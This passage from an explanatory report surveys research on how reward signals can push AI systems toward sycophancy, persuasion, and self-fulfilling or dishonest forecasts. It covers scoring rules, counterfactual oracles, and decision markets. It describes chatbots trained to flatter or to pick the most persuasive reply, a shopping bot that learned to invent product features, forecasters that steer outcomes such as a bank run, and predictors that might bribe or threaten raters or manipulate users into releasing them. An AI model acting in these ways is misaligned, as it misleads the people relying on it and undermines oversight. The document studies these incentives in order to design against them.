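The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for half of them. On a seven-point scale, that half rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so it may have influenced people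 partly by what it left out.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. It also doesn't prove that RLHF made the 11 models sycophantic. But it shows that real users give higher ratings to answers that worsen their judgement, so developers who train on those ratings will reward such answers.

### Training for persuasion

Researchers have also deliberately built systems that search for the most persuasive message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for political positions with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For some of the chatbots, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion.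 At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

The search added 2.3 points to the average shift for two open Llama models. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

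The study reports that methods which made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Several of its comparisons bear on why:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Send the most persuasive of 12 replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitate earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |
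| Use a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Tell the chatbot to invent information | No clear effect | −2.5 points |

Telling a chatbot to invent information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better, and chatbots that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. The loss of accuracy therefore looks like a by-product of saying more. This fits the five-reports example, where a true but selective message steered patients almost as well as a lie.

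A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 otherwise. Participants could barely tell when it was wrong. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

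Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says persuasion differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. But few people can inspect 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes, and these participants did not spot the false ones.

Participants in the same study also made a real decision about how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

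### From political opinions to personal decisions

These results come from people who had agreed to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The study assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

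The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument about politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. But someone who asks an AI about surgery has chosen the subject and wants to read the answer, so the main obstacle to political persuasion, getting people's attention, is missing. The small covert effect is therefore weak evidence that reports people request won't steer them.

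When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter can change their mind back before an election, but a patient who has an operation the week after reading a report can't undo it when the report's effect wears off.

People can also be wary of political argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbot warnings across 60 British policy issues. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a plain label had little effect. A person who asks for a forecast gets no such warning and has less reason to expect an argument.

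Other differences make outcome reports look safer. In the political studies, developers or researchers told the chatbots to persuade, and a chatbot answering a medical question normally has no such instruction. Participants also had little to lose by changing a survey answer, whereas a patient has more at stake and may ask a doctor for a second opinion. The political experiments show that searching over possible messages can find ones that change people's minds, that these messages don't need to contain false claims, and that readers are bad at noticing errors. None of them measured how far a forecast can move someone with a personal stake in the decision, so the size of the effect on a patient's choice is unknown.

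### Rating advice after the outcome

If people misjudge advice because they haven't yet seen its results, developers could ask them to rate it later. Liang and colleagues call this *hindsight* feedback. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so their method uses a model to simulate what the user does and what follows. The rater sees this simulation before judging the advice.

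One test used a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features and usually the prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close it came to the cheapest suitable option. Language models stood in for the customers and raters during training. When the raters gave their ratings right after the conversation, the customers' satisfaction rose during training while their scores fell. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked, such as an 8K screen.

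The researchers then tried two trained chatbots on 200 real people:

| Training | Rating before seeing the result (out of 5) | Rating after | Average result | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Immediate ratings couldn't tell good advice from bad.

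The simulation did not have to be very good. In a separate test, the average result was −0.71 with immediate ratings, 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model did. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do less damage than errors in a rater's expectations, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation through what it tells the customer. That holds as long as nobody trains the simulator on the same ratings.

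Hindsight works well in shopping because a customer who buys a television finds out whether it has the 8K screen the chatbot described. But a patient who has surgery after reading that complications are rare has an 85% chance of avoiding lasting complications, and will then see nothing to contradict the claim. Patients who decline surgery never learn how it would have gone. The shopping study has the same gap, since people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

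Many consequences also take years to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error in a rater's judgment of advice shrinks exponentially as the rater sees further into the future, but it can still shrink slowly. Suppose each year of a patient's life is given a value between 0 and 1, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. The total is then at most 10. A rater who has seen six years could still be missing up to 5.3 of it, and one who has seen 21 years could be missing up to 1.1.

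The larger problem is that hindsight feedback still scores a report by the choice it leads to. If raters judge only the result, the false claim still gets the best average score from patients who count complications as a loss of 40 points, because it leads more of them to choose surgery than any other report does. Hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes, but not the reward for steering people towards whatever the raters will count as a good result.

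### Leaving out what users do next

Developers could instead score a report as soon as the user has read it, so that the user's later behaviour doesn't affect the reward. In Williams and colleagues' smoking example, this would remove the chatbot's reward for leading people to smoke, because the good ratings came after they had smoked.

It would not have helped in the therapy setting, because those conversations lasted a single turn and the chatbot earned its rating directly from the user's reaction to its message. The chatbot still learned to encourage the vulnerable 2%. The patient who prefers to hear that complications are rare would likewise reward that claim immediately. Williams and colleagues mention several published proposals for removing the incentive to influence the people who give feedback, but doubt that any is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

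The two remedies therefore conflict. Hindsight feedback includes the user's choice in the reward so that first impressions don't mislead raters, while a reward that ignores later behaviour relies entirely on those impressions. A hospital that used either would still be training the system on how patients react to its reports.

Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward based on whether answers were correct, rather than on how people reacted to them. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This reward was possible because the reading questions and programming problems came with an answer key. An estimate of a patient's chance of surviving five years can't be checked against the result until five years later, and by then the report may have affected the result.

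## Predictions that change what they predict

A system trained on correct answers gains nothing by pleasing the user, but for some questions the correct answer depends on what the system says. If a newspaper announces that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A patient who reads that survival is unlikely may give up the exercises that would have helped. A system rewarded for accuracy can therefore increase its reward by making events easier to predict, as well as by predicting them better.

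### Rewarding an honest probability

To train for accuracy, developers need a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. Such a formula is a *proper scoring rule* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, and a forecast p that it will, the quadratic rule is

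```
score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²
```

If the system says 80% and the patient lives, it scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.92. If the patient dies, it scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.28. When the true chance is 80%, these average out at 0.68. Reporting 70% or 90% would bring the average down to 0.66, so neither modesty nor exaggeration pays. For any true chance q, the average is

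```
expected score = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)²
```

The part in square brackets measures how predictable the event is. It equals 1 for a certainty and 0.5 for a coin toss. The rest is a penalty for error. If the report can't change q, the forecaster controls only the penalty and does best by setting p equal to q.

Developers already train language models this way. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with five strictly proper rules on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only information from before each outcome. On 965 new questions, the average squared error fell from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the rule. Although the rules share the same ideal answer, predicted probabilities and observed frequencies differed by about 4 percentage points on average after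 training on one rule and by nearly 10 after training on another.

None of these forecasts could affect the news, because the events were over before training began. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasts can't affect the outcome. That condition no longer holds if people read the model's forecasts and act on them, and the developers then train the model on what happened.

### The bank run

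Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this condition in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write the probability of the event as q = f(p), where p is the announced forecast and f describes how the world reacts to it. A forecast that influences its own outcome is a *performative prediction*. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still accurate after it is announced, so f(p) = p. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score after accounting for its influence on the outcome.

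In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their savings. The reaction is

```
f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)
```

If one of the brackets is zero, f(p) equals p, which makes 10%, 60% and 90% the fixed points. Suppose instead that the AI announces a certain run:

```
f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946
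score if the run happens    = 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 =  1
score if it doesn't         = 2 × 0 − 1 − 0 = −1
expected score = 0.946 × 1 + 0.054 × (−1) = 0.892
```

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Predictability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
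| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain earns the highest score of any report. An AI trained to maximise this score would bring about a near-certain bank run, although it could have honestly announced 10% and the bank would probably have survived. It would do this only because a run that is 94.6% likely is easier to predict than one that is 10% likely. Checking the AI's record wouldn't reveal much, since the forecast is only 5.4 points too high.

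The table also shows why the highest-scoring report is rarely honest. Moving the announcement from 90% to 91% raises the actual chance to 90.6%. This makes the event more predictable, which adds about 0.01 to the score, while the penalty for the 0.4-point error is only about 0.00003 because the rule squares the error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 100% is also a fixed point is zero. For the quadratic rule, the exceptions are fixed points at exactly 50% and fixed points where a small change in the report has no effect on the actual chance.

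A dishonest report can still score better than an honest one even when each change in the report moves the true probability by less than the change itself. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point short of certainty, the paper constructs a world in which this happens and there is no other fixed point.

### How wrong the best report can be

The error has a limit. With two possible outcomes and the quadratic rule, it can't exceed

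```
|p − f(p)|  ≤  influence × |p − 0.5|
```

where influence is the number of points by which the true probability moves when the report moves by one point. Around an announcement of 100%, the bank's influence is 0.265, so the error could be up to 13 points. It is actually 5.4. A forecaster with no influence has no reason to misreport, and neither does one whose best report is 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated simple worlds in which the true probabilities change linearly with the report. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common, and some were large even when the forecaster had little influence. For 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, they found the optimal report and measured its distance from the true probabilities as the square root of the summed squared errors. The average distance was 0.10. Because these worlds were invented, the figures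 are weak evidence of how inaccurate a real forecaster's reports would be.

For questions with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. The penalty for misreporting grows exponentially with the forecast probability, so it always outweighs the gain from making the event more predictable. The authors doubt that the rule is usable, because it might require paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the reward is small. They prove that every equally accurate rule has this drawback.

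With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do it, and some error remains that grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence. The patient's question already has three outcomes: survival without complications, survival with complications, and death.

### Paying only for accuracy

Another approach is to stop paying for predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose to estimate the penalty for error on its own and grade forecasters by that. The estimate needs several cases with the same forecast. If n people receive forecast p and a share s of them have the outcome, it is

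```
estimated error = (s − p)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)
```

The subtraction corrects for luck, because even an accurate forecast rarely matches the observed share exactly. Suppose 50 patients receive a forecast of 80% survival and 36 of them (72%) survive. The squared difference is 0.0064, and subtracting 0.0041 for luck leaves an estimated squared error of 0.0023. For an accurate forecast, this estimate is zero on average, however predictable the outcome is.

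In the bank example, predicting a run with certainty no longer beats every other report. All three fixed points get a perfect grade, and all other reports do worse. But nobody can observe 50 runs on the same bank after the same announcement, so the method suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a single public event.

Audits are a third possibility. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who earns a proper score but pays a fine if an audit uncovers a misreport. Larger misreports are more likely to be caught. In one version, the announcement moves the true probability part of the way towards the announced figure. Suppose the event has a 70% chance beforehand and the announcement closes a quarter of the gap. With no audits, the expert does best under the quadratic rule by announcing 80%, which raises the true chance to 72.5%. If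 the expected fine equals the squared size of the misreport, the best announcement is 75%. If the expected fine is four times as large, it is 72%. Chan proves that no fine, however large, brings the best announcement down to exactly 70% under any strictly proper rule.

A flat fee works in this model. If the expert earns the same amount whatever happens, only the fine depends on the report, so honesty is best. Chan compares this to a salary with penalties for misconduct, but admits it isn't clear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A bigger difficulty is that the auditor has to know roughly what the honest forecast would have been, and people who could work that out for a difficult medical question would need the AI less.

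### Several accurate answers

Suppose one of these methods succeeds and the newspaper's AI only announces fixed points. It could still announce either a 10% or a 90% chance that the bank will fail, and either forecast would be accurate. The bank would probably survive after the first and probably fail after the second. The AI's choice between them must therefore depend on something other than accuracy.

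The scoring rule may determine which fixed point the AI reports. Oesterheld and colleagues show that strictly proper rules never give the best score to a fixed point that lies between others, which rules out 60% in the bank example. The exponential rule for two outcomes always favours one end of the range. In one version, a 90% chance of a run would score best, and swapping the outcomes would make 10% score best. Designers who know which outcome is better could choose the version that favours it, but they would be steering the bank's customers through an accurate forecast.

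Training can also leave the choice of fixed point to chance. The system treats the probability it last observed as given, reports it, observes the new probability, and repeats, instead of searching for the report that scores best after the world has reacted. If the newspaper first reports 50%, the chance of a run falls to 47.6% and eventually to 10%. If it first reports 70%, the chance rises to 71.8% and eventually to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues expect this to be safer because the system isn't choosing the fixed point to serve any goal, but the customers will still probably lose their bank if the newspaper happens to start at 70%.

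Economists and sociologists have long debated forecasts that affect their own outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) begins with Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing one could prevent it from coming true. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast can still exist. Their proofs used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees such a forecast if the world reacts to forecasts without sudden jumps.

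If the probability of the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once people act on it. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%, where distancing always prevents the outbreak and its absence always allows one. Any forecast above 50% then leads to no outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or lower leads to a certain one, so no single number is correct. A conditional forecast can still be correct, because it can state that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it.

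A conditional forecast works when it influences the outcome only through the condition it names. For example, "80% alive in five years given surgery" works if reading it affects survival only by affecting whether the patient has surgery, but not if a discouraging figure also makes patients skip their exercises. Even when a conditional forecast has a correct answer, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward giving it, because the forecaster can still influence which action people take.

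Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm that can choose its forecasts partly at random can always make them match outcomes on average, however people react to them. But he also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his invented example, a clinic tells every patient that they have a 50% chance of recovery. Half of them lose heart and stop treatment, and the other half recover, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. If the clinic had announced 100%, everyone would have kept up the treatment and recovered, and that forecast would also have been correct. Perdomo concludes that a forecaster can sometimes do better by steering people. That is sensible when the more predictable outcome is the good one, as in the clinic, but in the bank example a forecaster who followed the same reasoning would announce a run.

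Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them. He worries that an AI with several accurate answers can choose among them, and that a capable system could learn to use that choice. He proposes that the AI report a range determined by a fixed rule. The range is the smallest set of probabilities that meets two conditions. Whichever part of the set readers adopt and act on, the true probability stays inside the set, and every value in the set can arise in this way.

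If the set has to be a single interval, and the world's reaction meets some mild conditions, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point reached by repeated updating from there. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing. Updating takes it from 30% to 24.6%, then 19.5%, and eventually to 10%, so the AI reports "10% to 30%". The AI uses its knowledge of how readers react but can't use it to favour an outcome.

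The interval excludes 90%, where the chance could also settle. Heitzig offers a second version that includes every fixed point, but in the bank example it would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, a range almost useless to a saver. Designers still have to choose between the two versions. The AI also has to estimate how people would react to ranges that nobody has published, which Heitzig lists as an open problem. The proposal removes the AI's choice in theory, but nobody has tested whether a trained system would compute the range faithfully.

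### Hiding the answer

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke took a different route. They designed two oracles meant to be safe even if the AI would manipulate people whenever that paid. The first is the *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

1. A user asks a question whose answer a machine can later check, such as whether the bank will suffer a run this month.
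2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody has seen yet.
3. A random device that the oracle can't influence decides whether to hide the answer. It might do so 1% of the time.
4. If the device hides the answer, it stays hidden until the month is over. The machine then compares it with what happened and pays the oracle its score.
5. If the device releases the answer, the user reads it and the oracle gets nothing, whether it was right or wrong.

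In symbols, the oracle's reward is

```
R' = I_E × R
```

R is an ordinary proper score, and I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden (event E) and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore the probability of E times the average score when E happens. The oracle can't change that probability, so it can only increase its expected reward by improving its average score when the answer is hidden. The outcome can't depend on a hidden answer, so the proper scoring rule rewards honesty again.

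The forecast is scored only in the 1% of cases when the newspaper prints nothing. The chance of a run is then 30%, so an answer p scores 0.01 × [0.58 − 2(p − 0.3)²] on average. The best answer is 30%, which scores 0.0058, while an answer of 100% scores −0.004. In the other 99% of cases, the newspaper prints 30% and the chance of a run falls to 24.6%. The printed forecast is then 5.4 points too high, the same size of error as when the newspaper announced a certain run, but the bank has a 24.6% chance of a run instead of 94.6%.

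The design works only if each question is a separate episode, with no reward carried over to later ones. Otherwise the oracle could use an answer that people read to influence what happens the next time its answer is hidden. The random device also has to be secure, and no copy of a hidden answer may leak.

If the device hides 1% of its answers, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores to learn from, and a hospital would have to withhold some patients' forecasts for years. *Counterfactual planning* avoids this by hiding the answer only in the AI's model of the world. In the version that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes, the system predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer, but real users always receive it. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well the AI models that unread world. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues do, has much of the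 same benefit, because nobody had read the model's forecasts when those events took place.

A second oracle can undo the protection. Suppose two newspapers run nearly identical oracles on the same bank, each with its own random device. When one newspaper's device hides its answer, the other newspaper usually still prints a nearly identical one. The first oracle is then scored on what happens after people have read a forecast very like its own, so self-fulfilling answers can again raise its score. The newspapers could prevent this by sharing one device that hides both answers at once.

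### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of answers that the user has written in advance and made sure are safe to read. The oracle picks one and earns a score for accuracy. A choice among four answers carries two bits of information, too little to convey a survivor's story or instructions that lead someone to release the AI.

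An oracle limited to a short list of answers can still pick the one with the most useful effect. If the newspaper permits only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the AI earns the most by announcing 100%, the answer that ruins the bank. The hospital's list was also short, and its five messages were enough to steer most patients either way. A short list blocks elaborate manipulation by a very capable AI but does much less to prevent ordinary steering, where a single number or omission is enough.

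Splitting a long answer between oracles can also be risky. A user who needs ten bits could ask one oracle for the first five and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if the user can check the first half before asking for the second. If the user can check only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, so Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend questions that break down into parts that people can verify one at a time.

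### A forecast for a world without the forecast

The low-bandwidth oracle at least predicts outcomes in the user's actual world, whereas Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. Anyone who reads "assuming nobody reads this answer, the chance is 30%" knows that the assumption is false, and knew it would be when they asked. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the 30% applies to a situation they aren't in.

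How much this matters depends on the question. People who ask for a warning often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A regulator who asks about the bank needs to know what will happen if nobody steps in, and will be glad if the forecast then turns out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning* makes this point about risks in general, where people would like a prediction to prevent what it predicts. An answer of 30% is useful to the regulator as long as the report says it assumes no intervention.

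A saver deciding whether to withdraw money today, by contrast, needs the chance of a run after everyone else has read the newspaper, which is 24.6%, not 30%. The gap could be much larger if readers reacted more sharply to the forecast. The counterfactual oracle can't give the saver this number, because its training never rewards predicting how readers respond. A second calculation could estimate the response from the oracle's answer, but training that calculation on what readers do would bring back the original incentive.

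It also matters which hypothetical world is used when nobody in it reads the prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a predictive model for forecasts about a world in which people never see its predictions. The model then has to infer why they don't. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the best explanation might be something strange, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control, and the forecast would describe that world. Armstrong and O'Rorke's random device supplies a harmless explanation, that a lottery hid the answer, but it hides only that answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that the hypothetical world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all, because other systems could have the same influence. Forecasts about that world become less useful for a user's decision as it differs more from the real one.

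The objection is weakest when the patient asks about a specific treatment. If reading the report affects survival only through the decision to have surgery, the chance of survival given surgery is the same whether or not the patient reads it, so the counterfactual answer is correct. If the patient instead asks "Will I be alive in five years?", the hidden-answer forecast gives the chance of survival if the patient decides without seeing the forecast, but the patient wanted help with that decision. Bengio and colleagues try to get honest forecasts without hiding any, by excluding the effects of releasing a prediction from training.

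## Predictions about actions nobody takes

A patient choosing between surgery and a drug needs a forecast for each but will receive only one of the treatments. The hospital can later compare the forecast for that treatment with what happened, but nobody finds out whether the other forecast was right. A predictor may therefore go unpenalized for a false *conditional prediction* (a forecast of what would happen if someone took a given action), and that prediction can change which treatment the patient picks.

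### The untested lie

Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B succeeds 5% of the time. A user asks a predictor about both and takes the action with the higher reported chance of success. The developers score the forecast for that action with the quadratic rule from the bank example. Under this rule, an honest forecast of a chance q scores q² + (1 − q)² on average.

```
honest report: A 60%, B 5%   user takes A   0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52
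lie about A:   A 1%,  B 5%   user takes B   0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905
```

The lie raises the predictor's score by 74% and cuts the user's chance of success from 60% to 5%. It also can't be detected from the predictor's record. If 1,000 users received these reports, all of them would take B and about 50 would succeed, as predicted.

Lying raises the predictor's score when the worse action is the more predictable one. Here, B almost always fails, so its outcome is easy to predict. If B succeeded 45% of the time, the predictor would score only 0.505 on B and would do better by being honest.

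The treatment that the predictor has an incentive to favor depends on which outcomes the hospital scores. Honest survival forecasts earn 0.68 for surgery and 0.58 for the drug, while honest complication forecasts earn 0.745 and 0.961. The predictor therefore earns more from surgery if the hospital scores only survival, but more from the drug, by 1.54 to 1.43, if the hospital adds the two scores. The patient, who counts a complication as a loss of 40 points, would choose surgery after an honest report, by 74 points to 69.2. But if the predictor reports a 30% complication rate for surgery, double its honest forecast, surgery appears to be worth only 68 points. The patient then takes the drug, so nobody tests the 30% forecast.

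*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care ward that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the ward asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care. If the ward instead asks for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, the predictor scores best by saying 90% without it and something even higher with it. The ward then withholds the care, and 90% of these patients die.

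### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that when a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no *symmetric* scoring rule can guarantee that this action is really the best one. A symmetric rule gives the same score if someone swaps the names of the outcomes, so its designers don't have to say which outcomes are good. Hudson wants to keep this property because it is very hard to write down everything a person values.

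Othman and Sandholm's example used the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. One action succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. An honest forecaster gets an average score of −0.69, while one who understates the better action's chance of success gets −0.56. The problem is therefore not limited to the quadratic rule.

Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the outcome of every available action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind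 a 2/5 chance. The last trader believes solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind.

The market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. If this trader only corrects the solar figure, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar bets, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, and the correction earns an expected 2/9 of a point. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

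### Sometimes taking the worse action

Chen and colleagues make honesty pay by giving every action some chance of being tested. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, then divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action that came up:

```
payment = score for the chosen action / probability of choosing it
```

One analogy is a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions than others, students will neglect the rest. But if the assistant might grade any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded, students do best by working equally hard on all of them.

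Suppose the user takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. Dividing each score by the probability of the action taken cancels these probabilities, so the predictor's expected reward is the sum of its expected scores for both actions. If it reports honestly, it expects 0.52 + 0.905 = 1.425. If it reports 1% for A, it expects −0.176 + 0.905 = 0.729, so it no longer gains by lying.

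The drawback is that one user in 100 takes B, although everyone knows it is worse. The average chance of success falls only from 60% to 59.45%, but few people would accept even a 1% chance of being given a treatment that will probably kill them. The decision-maker can make that chance as small as they like, but Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't guarantee honest forecasts if any action has zero chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has a chance. A hospital could hardly earn that trust if forecasters expected it to overrule the lottery whenever a terrible treatment came up.

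Small probabilities also make training slow, as they do for the counterfactual oracle. If developers try B once in a million cases, they multiply the score for that case by a million. Bad actions harm nobody in a simulation, and *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trains simulated agents with scores divided by the probability of the action taken.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts of something people can observe whichever action they take. For example, a hospital might ask for one forecast of how the next 100 other patients who have surgery will fare, and another for the next 100 who take the drug. It can then check both forecasts and let this patient choose freely. The forecasts are useful to the patient only if those 200 people are similar enough to them.

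### Paying for results

A firm can also give its adviser shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action to a firm that always follows the advice. If the expert earns 1 point for a success and nothing for a failure, the expected score is 0.60 for recommending A and 0.05 for recommending B. The expert therefore recommends A, and the firm doesn't have to test B occasionally.

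To learn the 60% as well, the firm can sell shares at a rising price. In a simple version, the expert reports a chance of success m and receives

```
payment = m × y − m² / 2        (y = 1 for success, 0 for failure)
```

The expert is in effect buying m shares, each costing a little more than the last, and should stop when the next share costs more than it is worth. On average, the expert earns 0.18 by recommending A and reporting 60%, 0.175 by recommending A and reporting 50%, and at most about 0.001 by recommending B.

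Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the firm can't learn much more than this from the expert. The payments can reward honesty about which action is best and its expected value, but not about the separate probabilities behind that value. If the patient counts a complication as a loss of 40 points, surgery with 80% survival and 15% complications is worth 74 points, and so is surgery with 78% survival and 10% complications. The expert therefore has no reason to report one rather than the other. If the patient later raises the loss to 90, surgery is worth 66.5 points under the first description and 69 under the second. The drug is worth 68.2, so it is better than surgery under the first description but worse under the second.

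If the firm did reward accuracy about these details, the expert could again gain by recommending whatever is easiest to predict. Similarly, a firm with several experts can't let any of them bet against its project, because that expert would then profit from giving bad advice.

Shares also give the predictor a stake in the user's choice. This does no harm while the firm follows every recommendation, but with a hesitant patient, the predictor is again rewarded for sending the most persuasive report. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's 2024 post on the joint scoring method, raises the related objection that someone has to judge how good the result was. If the user does so afterwards, a capable predictor could increase its reward through bribery or threats.

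Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case where two experts divide the work. One knows the best action, recommends it, and earns a share of the result. The other forecasts the outcome of that action and is rewarded by a quadratic score. Because the forecaster can't change the choice, they maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, and the firm gets the full set of probabilities. But the firm still has to pay the expert who recommends the action according to how well it turns out.

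### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson (2024), in the first version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids payment for results by making two predictors compete. Both forecast every action. After the user acts, each predictor receives its own score for that action minus the other's, so the two payments always add up to zero. With the quadratic rule, Predictor 1's expected payment is

```
payment to 1 = 2 × (p₂ − q)² − 2 × (p₁ − q)²
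```

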